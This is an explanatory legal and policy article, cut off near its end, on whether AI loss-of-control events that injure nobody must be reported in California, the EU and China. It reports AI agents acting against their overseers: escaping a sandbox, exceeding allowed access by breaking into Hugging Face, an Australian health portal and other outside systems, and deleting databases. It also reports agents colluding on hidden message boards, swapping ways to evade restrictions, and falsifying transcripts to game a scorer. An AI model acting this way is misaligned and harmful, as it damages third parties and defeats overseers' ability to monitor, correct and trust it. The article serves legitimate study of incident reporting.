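# Must an AI loss-of-control event that injures nobody be reported? The rules in California, the European Union and China

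## What a loss-of-control event without physical harm is, and who might have to be told

In a loss-of-control event, an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts outside the limits that its developer or user set, and nobody stops it at once. The system may leave a test environment, post on a stranger's website or read another company's files. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes a series of such events that leading developers disclosed between May and September 2026. Such an event can do a great deal of damage, or none, without killing or injuring anyone, and it is then not obvious whether the company responsible has to tell a public authority.

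Three sets of rules bear on that question. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied to developers of the largest models since 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of AI systems. In China, the closest reporting duty comes from the rules on cybersecurity incidents, which apply to anyone who runs a network. None of the three defines "loss-of-control event", so a company has to compare what happened with the harms or conduct each law lists.

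### Agents, sandboxes and misaligned goals

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI agent roughly as a system that carries out a task by planning several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and acting on its surroundings with little human intervention. The difference between an agent and a chatbot matters for reporting because a chatbot's bad answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it, whereas an agent with a password can delete a file by itself.

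Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment that imitates real systems and blocks or restricts internet access. How well a sandbox protects outsiders depends on how well it is configured. If there is a gap in its network restrictions, an agent looking for a shortcut through its task can end up on a real company's server.

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable models of its day. The World Internet Conference sets no threshold of size or computing power for the term, and notes that the boundary moves as the technology changes. A statute that puts duties on companies needs a threshold they can check. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets it at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, including later fine-tuning. For very capable models trained with less computation, the statute encourages reports but does not require them.

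An AI system may depart from its instructions because of ordinary error or because of misalignment, according to a September 2026 brief from a scientific panel set up by the United Nations General Assembly, quoted by Common Dreams in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. An ordinary system may go wrong because it lacks knowledge, misunderstands a request or slips at random, and a more competent system will usually do this less. Misalignment is the harder case, in which a capable system's actions consistently work together towards a goal that conflicts with what the user intended. More competence can make misalignment worse, because the system gets better at pursuing that goal.

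This distinction matters little for a reporting duty that depends on damage, because the owner of a deleted database has lost it whatever the reason. It matters more in California, where one kind of event is reportable only if the model deceived its developer.

### What "loss of control" covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control strictly, as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives the UN panel's definition, which includes milder cases because it covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, has similar wording.

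Whether an event counts as a loss of control can depend on the definition used. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding system that wiped an entire production database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Under the Code's wording, this is arguably a loss of control, because the user could not reliably direct the system. A model that cheats on a test might also qualify. Neither case comes close to meeting the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people regained control without difficulty.

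Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose grading such events instead of arguing over one definition. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the standard example is human extinction. A deviation can cause up to roughly $1.4 billion in economic damage, which could ruin a company. The researchers took that limit from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted it for inflation, and they warn that none of the boundaries is exact. An agent that escapes a sandbox and stops when an engineer cuts its connection is at the very bottom of the scale.

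SB 53 makes loss of control of a frontier model a reportable category, but "loss of control" is not among the statute's twelve defined terms. The omission probably matters less than it seems, because the category also requires death or bodily injury.

### Physical harm, other harm and no harm

Physical harm means death or bodily injury. An event that injures nobody may still do other harm, such as lost data, lost money, damaged property, interrupted services or infringed rights. Some events do no harm at all, as when an agent gets out of its sandbox, reaches the internet and does nothing there.

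The incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, includes a case of harm without injury. According to its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, several developers reported that an OpenAI model had deleted files and whole databases without authorization. The monitor classes this as an AI incident with economic or property harm. An AI system writes the monitor's explanations, and the OECD does not present them as its official view, but the label follows from the OECD's own definitions.

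Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set those definitions out. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of four harms:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
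- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. A near miss, which could have caused harm but did not, is therefore a hazard and not an incident. An incident is defined as "serious" if it leads to, for example, death, serious harm to health, or a disruption of infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible. Perset and Aranda aligned the definition of a serious incident with the one then under discussion for the EU AI Act.

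The explanatory notes show how broad the categories are. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and an organisation's financial losses and reputational damage count as harm to property. A breach of rights counts even if nothing is damaged. Fewer events are therefore harmless than it may seem. If an agent opens another firm's customer records and changes nothing, it may still have infringed the privacy of the people in them, and that may be enough for an incident under the OECD's definition. To call an event harmless, a company has to know what the agent read as well as what it altered.

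Definitions of "incident" vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, both count near misses as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions and finds that most of those written for policy, including the OECD's and the EU's, require harm to have occurred. An event's inclusion in a public database is therefore poor evidence that anyone had a legal duty to report it.

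### Duties that wait for harm and duties that do not

Lawmakers can require people to report an event because it caused harm or because it revealed a danger. Many places base the duty to report road accidents on harm, so a driver must report a crash that injures someone or causes more than a set amount of damage, but not a near miss.

In aviation, by contrast, if two airliners pass much too close to each other, the near miss must be investigated even if both land safely. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites the international civil aviation rules, which require such investigations on a no-blame principle. It also cites the World Health Organization's rules on smallpox, under which a country must report even a single case. That case is already a harm, but the duty exists because it may endanger everybody else.

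A reporting duty that depends on harm is easier to apply, because a company can usually establish that people died or property was destroyed, and the regulator is not overwhelmed by reports of trivial faults. But the report arrives after the damage, if at all. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see the dangerous event but never the result. For instance, it may discover that somebody has copied its model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, but it cannot see what the thief does with them on somebody else's computers.

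A reporting duty that depends on danger covers this situation but is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide what could plausibly have happened, and engineers can imagine a bad outcome for nearly any bug. The United Nations panel names aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as fields where people learned to manage high-risk systems partly through incident reporting, though one of its members doubts that these practices will be enough for more capable agents.

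SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues found one provision in the two laws that applies without confirmed harm, SB 53's category for models that deceive their developer, and they treat the EU's category for infringements of fundamental rights as a partial exception. China's cybersecurity rules are also based on damage, but to networks and data, so an event can be reportable even if it injures nobody.

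### The three duties side by side

Such reporting duties are still uncommon. The World Internet Conference assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, found only three provisions that state both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report, two of them in EU law.

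The EU's AI Act requires reports from two groups. Providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment or running critical infrastructure, report to the national regulators that the Act calls market surveillance authorities. Providers of systemic-risk models, which are general-purpose models subject to extra rules because of their capabilities or reach, report to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. In California, reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and in China they go to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

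| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report | Is the report public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers: whoever trains, or starts training, a model above 10^26 operations | Cal OES; if death or serious injury is imminent, a suitable authority such as the police | No. Public records law does not reach it. From 2027 Cal OES sends the legislature and governor a yearly anonymized summary |
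| AI Act (European Union) | Providers of high-risk AI systems; providers of systemic-risk models | National market surveillance authorities; the AI Office | No general duty to publish, and the authorities owe confidentiality |
| Cybersecurity incident rules (China) | Network operators: owners, managers and service providers of networks | CAC, through its national reporting system | No. The report goes to the authorities |

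As the second column shows, one event can raise reporting duties for two companies. If one company's agent breaks into another company's server, the agent's developer has to check SB 53, while under rules like China's the server's owner may also have a duty, even though it built no AI. Given the last column, outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has reported. A company that says nothing publicly may still have reported, and a blog post does not replace a report to the authority. In California, members of the public as well as developers can submit confidential reports through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

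In California, a frontier developer must report an event that injures nobody only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, or if the event caused more than $1 billion in property damage. In the European Union, a provider must report an event without injuries if it led to another harm in the AI Act's definition, such as serious harm to property or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, but a near miss that caused no such harm falls outside that definition. In China, a network operator must report an event once the damage to networks, data or services reaches a reportable grade, whether or not anyone was hurt or an AI system was the cause.

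## The facts to establish first, with the events of 2026

To apply any of these tests, a company needs a record of what happened. Seven facts do most of the work:

1. What the system did. "The agent escaped" is too vague to compare with any of the laws. The record should separate what the agent read, copied, changed and deleted from what it only attempted.
2. Whether the model was on the market, in internal use or still in training. SB 53 covers a developer from the start of training, so an unreleased model counts. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates what companies place on the market, so an accident in training is a harder case there.
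3. Whether an evaluation was running, and what behaviour it was designed to elicit. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. SB 53's category for deception leaves out behaviour that an evaluation set out to produce.
4. Whether the system deceived its developer. In California, deception can make an event reportable even if it did no harm.
5. Whose systems, data or property the system touched. An outsider may have lost something that the law protects, and may also have a reporting duty of its own.
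6. How much money the event cost and how many people it affected. A harm can be real and still too small to report. California's property threshold is $1 billion, and the grades in China's rules rise with the damage.
7. Who noticed, and when. California's 15 days for reporting run from discovery, so the date matters as much as the name.

The third fact can be hard to establish because a model can do more than the test called for. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an April test of an early version of Mythos, a model made by Anthropic. A researcher asked it to escape from a closed-off system and send a message back. The model did so, then also built a route to the wider internet. The test was designed to elicit the escape, but arguably not the route to the internet. A company should therefore keep the exact instructions it gave,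 since the name of the test won't show which actions it was designed to elicit.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that deception is hard to define for AI agents, especially if the definition depends on what the agent intended. Engineers can at least look for observable signs by checking whether the agent altered its logs, disguised a command or gave a false account of its work, and who would have read the false version.

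Arnold and Llerena also list questions that bear on how worrying an event is, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressures the task created, how far the safeguards differed from those on released models, and whether the developer had seen anything similar before. Existing US state laws require little more in a report than a date and a short summary, so regulators may never see the answers. The developer still needs them, because SB 53's deception category also depends on whether the event demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk.

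### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

According to OpenAI's longer technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers between 10 and 13 July, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for several internal services. One agent changed a private repository, but none of its changes reached Hugging Face's live products. Agents also accessed data belonging to Hugging Face's users. One downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, and another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public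 one.

A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model sold to the public, was also involved, but in a test configuration with reduced safeguards.

The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, so OpenAI wanted its agents to hack, but only their assigned targets. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI says none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. KQED reads SB 53 as excluding this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably does not apply, because nobody designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company. Their reading looks closer to the statute, which excludes behaviour that a test was meant to bring out, not everything that happens during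 the test.

The best evidence on deception comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

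Roughly 7% of the transcripts (logs of an agent's reasoning and actions) that the three evaluators examined contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face had a similar purpose and that the agents mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online.

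It is unclear whether fooling a scorer amounts to deceiving the developer. The scorer was OpenAI's, and the company's staff would read the same transcripts to find out what an agent had done, so a false entry could mislead them too. But the agents seem to have been trying to pass, which is different from trying to escape supervision. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August findings strengthen the case for deception but don't settle it.

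The inquiry also had limits. The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the inquiry did not cover the company's own handling of the event.

Outsiders besides Hugging Face were also involved. OpenAI reports that the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored stolen material using an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena call the monetary harm limited but give no figure.

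Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It contained the attack, informed law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and they linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

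Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI shut down and rebuilt the affected service, and the cyber evaluations resumed two days later.

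The date of discovery therefore depends on what counts as the event. The Hugging Face breach happened in July, but somebody at OpenAI knew in May that an agent had got out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in a lawsuit against OpenAI, attributes to the company the claim that it learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. According to the technical report, however, OpenAI's own alert came first.

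A Cal OES official told state legislators in August that the event did not meet SB 53's threshold, Mission Local reports.

### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

The agents that used DseWiki did much less damage. DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, but it had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September), Seetharaman and Satter reported that AI agents had turned it into a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. OpenAI later confirmed its role.

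*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the timeline from the outside researchers who found the messages. Agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting links to DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed and started cleaning up on 2 June. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week, and the agents made backup copies in response to the moderator deleting pages. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

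Published totals vary. Reuters gives more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages, posted under 3,700 names that the agents chose. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* helps reconcile these figures, because it reports about 18,000 posts in all and nearly 17,000 edits that the researchers identified individually. The difference doesn't matter here, because none of the three laws makes reporting depend on the number of edits.

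The accounts also disagree about the test, which matters more. Ars Technica thought it was probably meant to gauge hacking ability. Willison describes it as a web research benchmark for which the agents had controlled access to the internet. Willison's version seems more likely, because the title of one backup page referred to data on construction wages, an odd thing to look up in a hacking test. If he is right, the agents did not escape onto the internet, and what they did wrong was to write on it and communicate with one another. Willison also believes the models were still in training, but OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this.

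There is plenty of evidence of concealment, but not all of it involves hiding from the developer. Backup pages, for example, hid messages from the wiki's moderator. Messages advising agents how to mask their behaviour from OpenAI are closer to what California's deception category describes, but they do not show that any agent succeeded in hiding anything. Determining whether any did would require OpenAI's monitoring records.

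The wiki's operator had to deal with unwanted posts and a long clean-up, but none of these accounts reports a financial loss. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that description.

The moderator noticed the posts in June, and the outside researchers found them in late August. The date OpenAI learned of them is less certain. Reuters' sources said company officials had learned of the episode weeks before the story appeared. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down, which would probably mean OpenAI knew in June.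 The European Commission has confirmed that it received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but has not confirmed when.

OpenAI handled its two cases through different procedures. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI said publicly that it had regarded the wiki incident as an instance of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, while the Hugging Face case went through its standard security incident response. The choice of procedure could easily affect the record, because a security team normally establishes whose data an intruder reached and when, while researchers studying a model's behaviour may have no reason to ask.

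Researchers have since found more sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) covers the first of them, and *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) describes volunteers who keep finding others. Outsiders can count the edits on a public page but usually can't tell which model made them or what test it was taking, so only the developer can complete the record.

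### Anthropic's models, an Australian health portal and deleted databases

After OpenAI's disclosure, the public learned of several more incidents in which AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to the production systems that run outside organisations' live services. Mission Local mentions these incidents only briefly and does not name the models or the organisations affected.

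If such an incident happens during a test, how the developer set it up is an important fact. If a faulty set-up lets an agent reach a real company during a hacking exercise, the agent may attack the company as though it were part of the exercise, without deceiving anybody. The company's loss is the same whether or not the agent deceived anybody. The faulty set-up could therefore weaken the argument for reporting under California's deception category, but it would not affect a duty based on damage.

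In June, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's national health portal by exploiting what seemed to be a serious weakness in the health agency's systems. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, according to CPO Magazine, which says this was probably the first time an AI agent had breached a national government's system on its own. The California Attorney General's complaint mentions attacks by OpenAI's agents on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, though its introduction does not name Australia.

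The most important fact in this case is whether the agent stopped at a login page or opened patients' records, because merely reading them can infringe privacy.

Unlike the other cases, the deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol happened during ordinary use of a released model, outside any evaluation. According to the OECD monitor's entry, the losses affected users and their businesses in several parts of the world, and OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. The entry attributes the deletions to how the model interpreted users' instructions and permissions. However, the entry is a machine-written summary of press articles, so it is weak evidence for the cause, and it gives no total for the money lost or the number of people affected.

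In such a case the customer has most of the facts. OpenAI can see at most what its model did, while the customer knows whether a backup existed and how long the business was offline. A developer will probably have to ask the customer to find out whether a deletion was serious.

### How often such events happen

The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This number is hard to interpret because it comes from one side of a lawsuit, and the complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control or give the number of tests OpenAI ran. The Hugging Face attack, for example, could count as one loss of control, or as about 700 if each agent counts separately.

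Wijk and colleagues come closer to giving a rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs that began on 8 July. About 1,200 of them, or around 6% at most, used the message board, and fewer still joined the attack. But OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and many of the agents involved were stuck on unsolvable tasks, so the figure cannot be applied to customers' everyday use.

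All the events here involve models from American companies. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures, and Meta has since reported some. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no such event, or may not have looked for one, so these cases are weak evidence of which companies have the problem.

### The events compared

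A dash means that the accounts cited above do not settle the point.

| Fact | Hugging Face | German wiki | Anthropic's models | Australian health portal | Deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Broke into servers; copied code and data | Posted thousands of messages | Gained unauthorised access to production systems | Broke into a government system | Deleted files and databases |
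| Status of the model | Mainly an internal prototype; also GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards | Probably in training | — | — | Released |
| Evaluation | Hacking test against assigned targets | Probably a web research test | — | — | None |
| Deception of the developer | Falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated | Advice on hiding; success unclear | — | — | — |
| Whose systems or data | Hugging Face and its users; users of two other services; OpenAI | A public wiki | Outside organisations | Australia's health agency | OpenAI's customers |
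| Loss and people affected | No injuries; "limited" monetary harm | Clean-up work | — | — | Lost data; no total |
| Who noticed, and when | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | Moderator on 2 June; researchers in late August; OpenAI possibly in June | — | Government learned of it in September | Users |

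## California: three categories that need harm and one that does not

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report what it calls critical safety incidents. Section 22757.11(d) of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces as enacted, lists four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, that results in death or bodily injury;
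2. harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, provided that this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An event that injures nobody can qualify only under the second item, if it destroys enough property, or under the fourth, which requires no damage.

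### How much harm is enough

Under the loss-of-control category, a developer must report an event that injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious. If an escaped agent interfered with a factory's machines and a worker broke a finger as a result, the developer would have to report it. If the same agent wiped the factory's order books and hurt nobody, the loss-of-control category would not apply, however much money the factory lost.

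The category for catastrophic harm takes its scale from the definition of catastrophic risk. The risk has to be foreseeable and material. It has to be a risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, in a single incident. And in that incident the model has to do at least one of these things:

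- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Losses under $1 billion very probably fall outside the category. SB 53 does not state outright that the harm must be as large as the risk, but a risk of $1 billion in damage has hardly materialised if the damage comes to $1 million. Property damage alone can be enough, because the definition joins casualties and monetary damage with "or". An agent that escaped and destroyed $2 billion worth of data centres with nobody inside would have caused a critical safety incident.

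Property includes intangible property, so stolen code and deleted data can count towards the total, though a fall in share prices does not. The damage must also come from one incident, so a developer does not have to add up the damage from small accidents over a year. None of the 2026 events has a published loss near $1 billion.

Developers could also argue that a wholly new kind of accident was not "foreseeable". After the events of 2026, that argument would be hard to defend for cyberattacks by escaped agents.

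SB 53 includes evading the developer's control in its definition of catastrophic risk, but it does not require developers to report evasion alone. If a model escapes that control and does nothing else, the risk has not materialised and nobody is hurt, so the developer has to report only if the model also deceived it in the way the fourth category describes. SB 53 does require large developers to publish how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use, though they may not have to report such an event when it happens.

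This fits poorly with the legislature's stated reasons for the law. In its findings, the legislature listed loss of control among the possible causes of catastrophe and justified timely reporting partly as a way to respond when models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. A report made after the first injury comes late for that purpose.

### What changed between July and September 2025

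The categories changed before the bill was enacted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection issued two staff analyses, both titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The first, for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes the bill as it stood on 8 July. The second, for a hearing on 11 September, covers the version of 5 September, whose four categories match the enacted ones.

| Category | Version of 8 July 2025 | Version of 5 September 2025 |
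|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any unauthorised access, change or copying | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm from a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Harm from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury, or damage of any size to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury only |
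| Deception | Any deception of the developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same, but it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

One change since July, according to the September analysis, is that "certain categories" now cover only incidents that actually result in harm. Strictly speaking, this is true only of the model-weights category, which did not require harm before. The loss-of-control category already required harm, and the change to it removed the part about money and property. The deception category was also narrowed, but its new condition concerns danger rather than actual harm, so a developer may still have to report a deception that damaged nothing.

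Lawmakers widened the category for catastrophic harm by halving the number of casualties required, but they narrowed it in two other ways. They removed a phrase that had let the $1 billion accumulate over a "scheme, or course of conduct". They also limited the cyberattacks covered to those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, whereas the July text had covered a model that could merely assist in an attack.

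The change to the loss-of-control category mattered most for events without physical harm. The July text set no minimum for financial or property damage. A developer would have had to report if its model escaped its control and caused someone else repair costs, and arguably also if its model deleted a customer's database against instructions. Hugging Face's clean-up costs might have been enough to require a report under that version.

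The September analysis says lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright, and three other groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the September hearing that he had worked intensively with stakeholders, including Governor Newsom's administration, before the last amendments, according to a transcript from CalMatters, a California news organisation.

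It is not clear who asked for the death-or-injury condition. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the final floor vote, prints long extracts from a joint letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. In those extracts, the groups object to the reporting deadline, the fines and the focus on large companies, but not to the incident categories, which the September amendments had already narrowed. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post written after Newsom signed the bill, also traces the condition to those amendments. The amendments appeared in print less than a week before the September hearing, and the committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to reconsider their positions.

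### The deception category, phrase by phrase

A developer must report an incident under the deception category only if the incident meets every element of that category. LawAI, a legal research institute, tested the Hugging Face attack against all four categories and concluded that the other three do not apply. It thought the attack might meet one or more elements of the deception category, but found it far less clear that the attack met all of them.

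SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques". In ordinary usage, deceiving somebody means giving them a false belief, so an agent that edits its log to hide what it did has used a deceptive technique, but one that only exploits a bug in a firewall has not. The Hugging Face case includes two possible deceptive techniques. Wijk and colleagues found falsified transcript entries, and LawAI points to the agents' attempt to complete OpenAI's evaluation with stolen material. The second could count because handing in somebody else's answers deceives the examiner, even if the student never says anything false.

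The deception must be "against the frontier developer". The agents may well have deceived Hugging Face when they used stolen credentials to enter its systems, but that does not count under this category. If a released model deletes a customer's files and then lies to the customer about it, the lie does not make the event reportable either. The definition of catastrophic risk, by contrast, includes evading the control of a developer or a user.

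The model must also use the deception "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer. This wording suggests that deception has to be the means of subversion, which is the hardest requirement for the Hugging Face case to meet. The clearest subversion was the escape, but according to KQED the models escaped by exploiting an unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them, which required no deception. The falsified entries were the clearest deception, but the agents seem to have written those for the automated scorer. To meet the requirement, somebody would have to show either that the scorer was part of OpenAI's monitoring or that the false entries kept staff from noticing the escape. The first argument has some support, because the agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, and checking an agent's conduct is a kind of monitoring.

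A failed attempt to defeat the developer's monitoring could probably still qualify, because the phrase describes what the model uses deception for.

California exempts deception in an "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI's hacking test was not designed to elicit that, so KQED reads the exemption too broadly when it says the test is covered. Mission Local also reads it too broadly when it describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation, because the exemption applies only to the deception category. If an agent injured somebody during a test, the developer would have to report it as a loss of control, whatever the test was for.

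OpenAI could make a better argument for the exemption. It had switched off the models' safety filters and told them to exploit weaknesses in software, and they got through the barrier by exploiting a weakness in its software. The company could say that the test was designed to bring out this kind of behaviour and that the models merely aimed it at the wrong target. But this would excuse the escape at most, because OpenAI had not asked for false entries in the transcripts.

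The last condition, that the deception happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the vaguest, because SB 53 sets no baseline for the increase. The natural baseline is the developer's own latest assessment, since large developers already have to assess catastrophic risk. Perversely, a developer that had rated its model as very dangerous could then argue that a frightening event showed no increase in risk.

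The Hugging Face attack is fairly good evidence of an increase in catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the agents did both. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI safety experts thought OpenAI might have crossed its internal red lines. Earlier in the year, the company had argued that it did not owe extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model had not shown long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to operate independently for extended periods. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly operated independently for days.

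OpenAI's answer is that the attack came from an unusual combination of test conditions, including the reduced safeguards, which do not represent how it normally deploys its models. The company's John Lindsay said this at a joint hearing of two California Assembly committees on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). His point is relevant to whether customers are in danger, but SB 53 counts risk from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it, so a danger that exists only inside the company can still be a catastrophic risk. A stronger objection is that breaking into one company at limited cost does not show that the same agents could do $1 billion in damage.

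The evaluation exemption probably does not excuse OpenAI from reporting, and it is arguable whether the risk condition is met. The link between the agents' deception and their escape is in doubt, and without better evidence of it, a developer could decide in good faith not to report.

Anthropic's incidents are an easier case. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that the company had searched about 141,000 test logs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a partner running the tests had left the connection open. The organisations' names closely resembled those of the fictional targets in the exercise. Guru said that Claude did not break out of anything, since it already had internet access.

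If her account is complete, nobody deceived Anthropic, so the deception category does not apply. Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about such models.

### OpenAI's monitoring disclosure of October 2026

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring. These cases did far less damage than the Hugging Face attack, but they come closer to the wording of the deception category.

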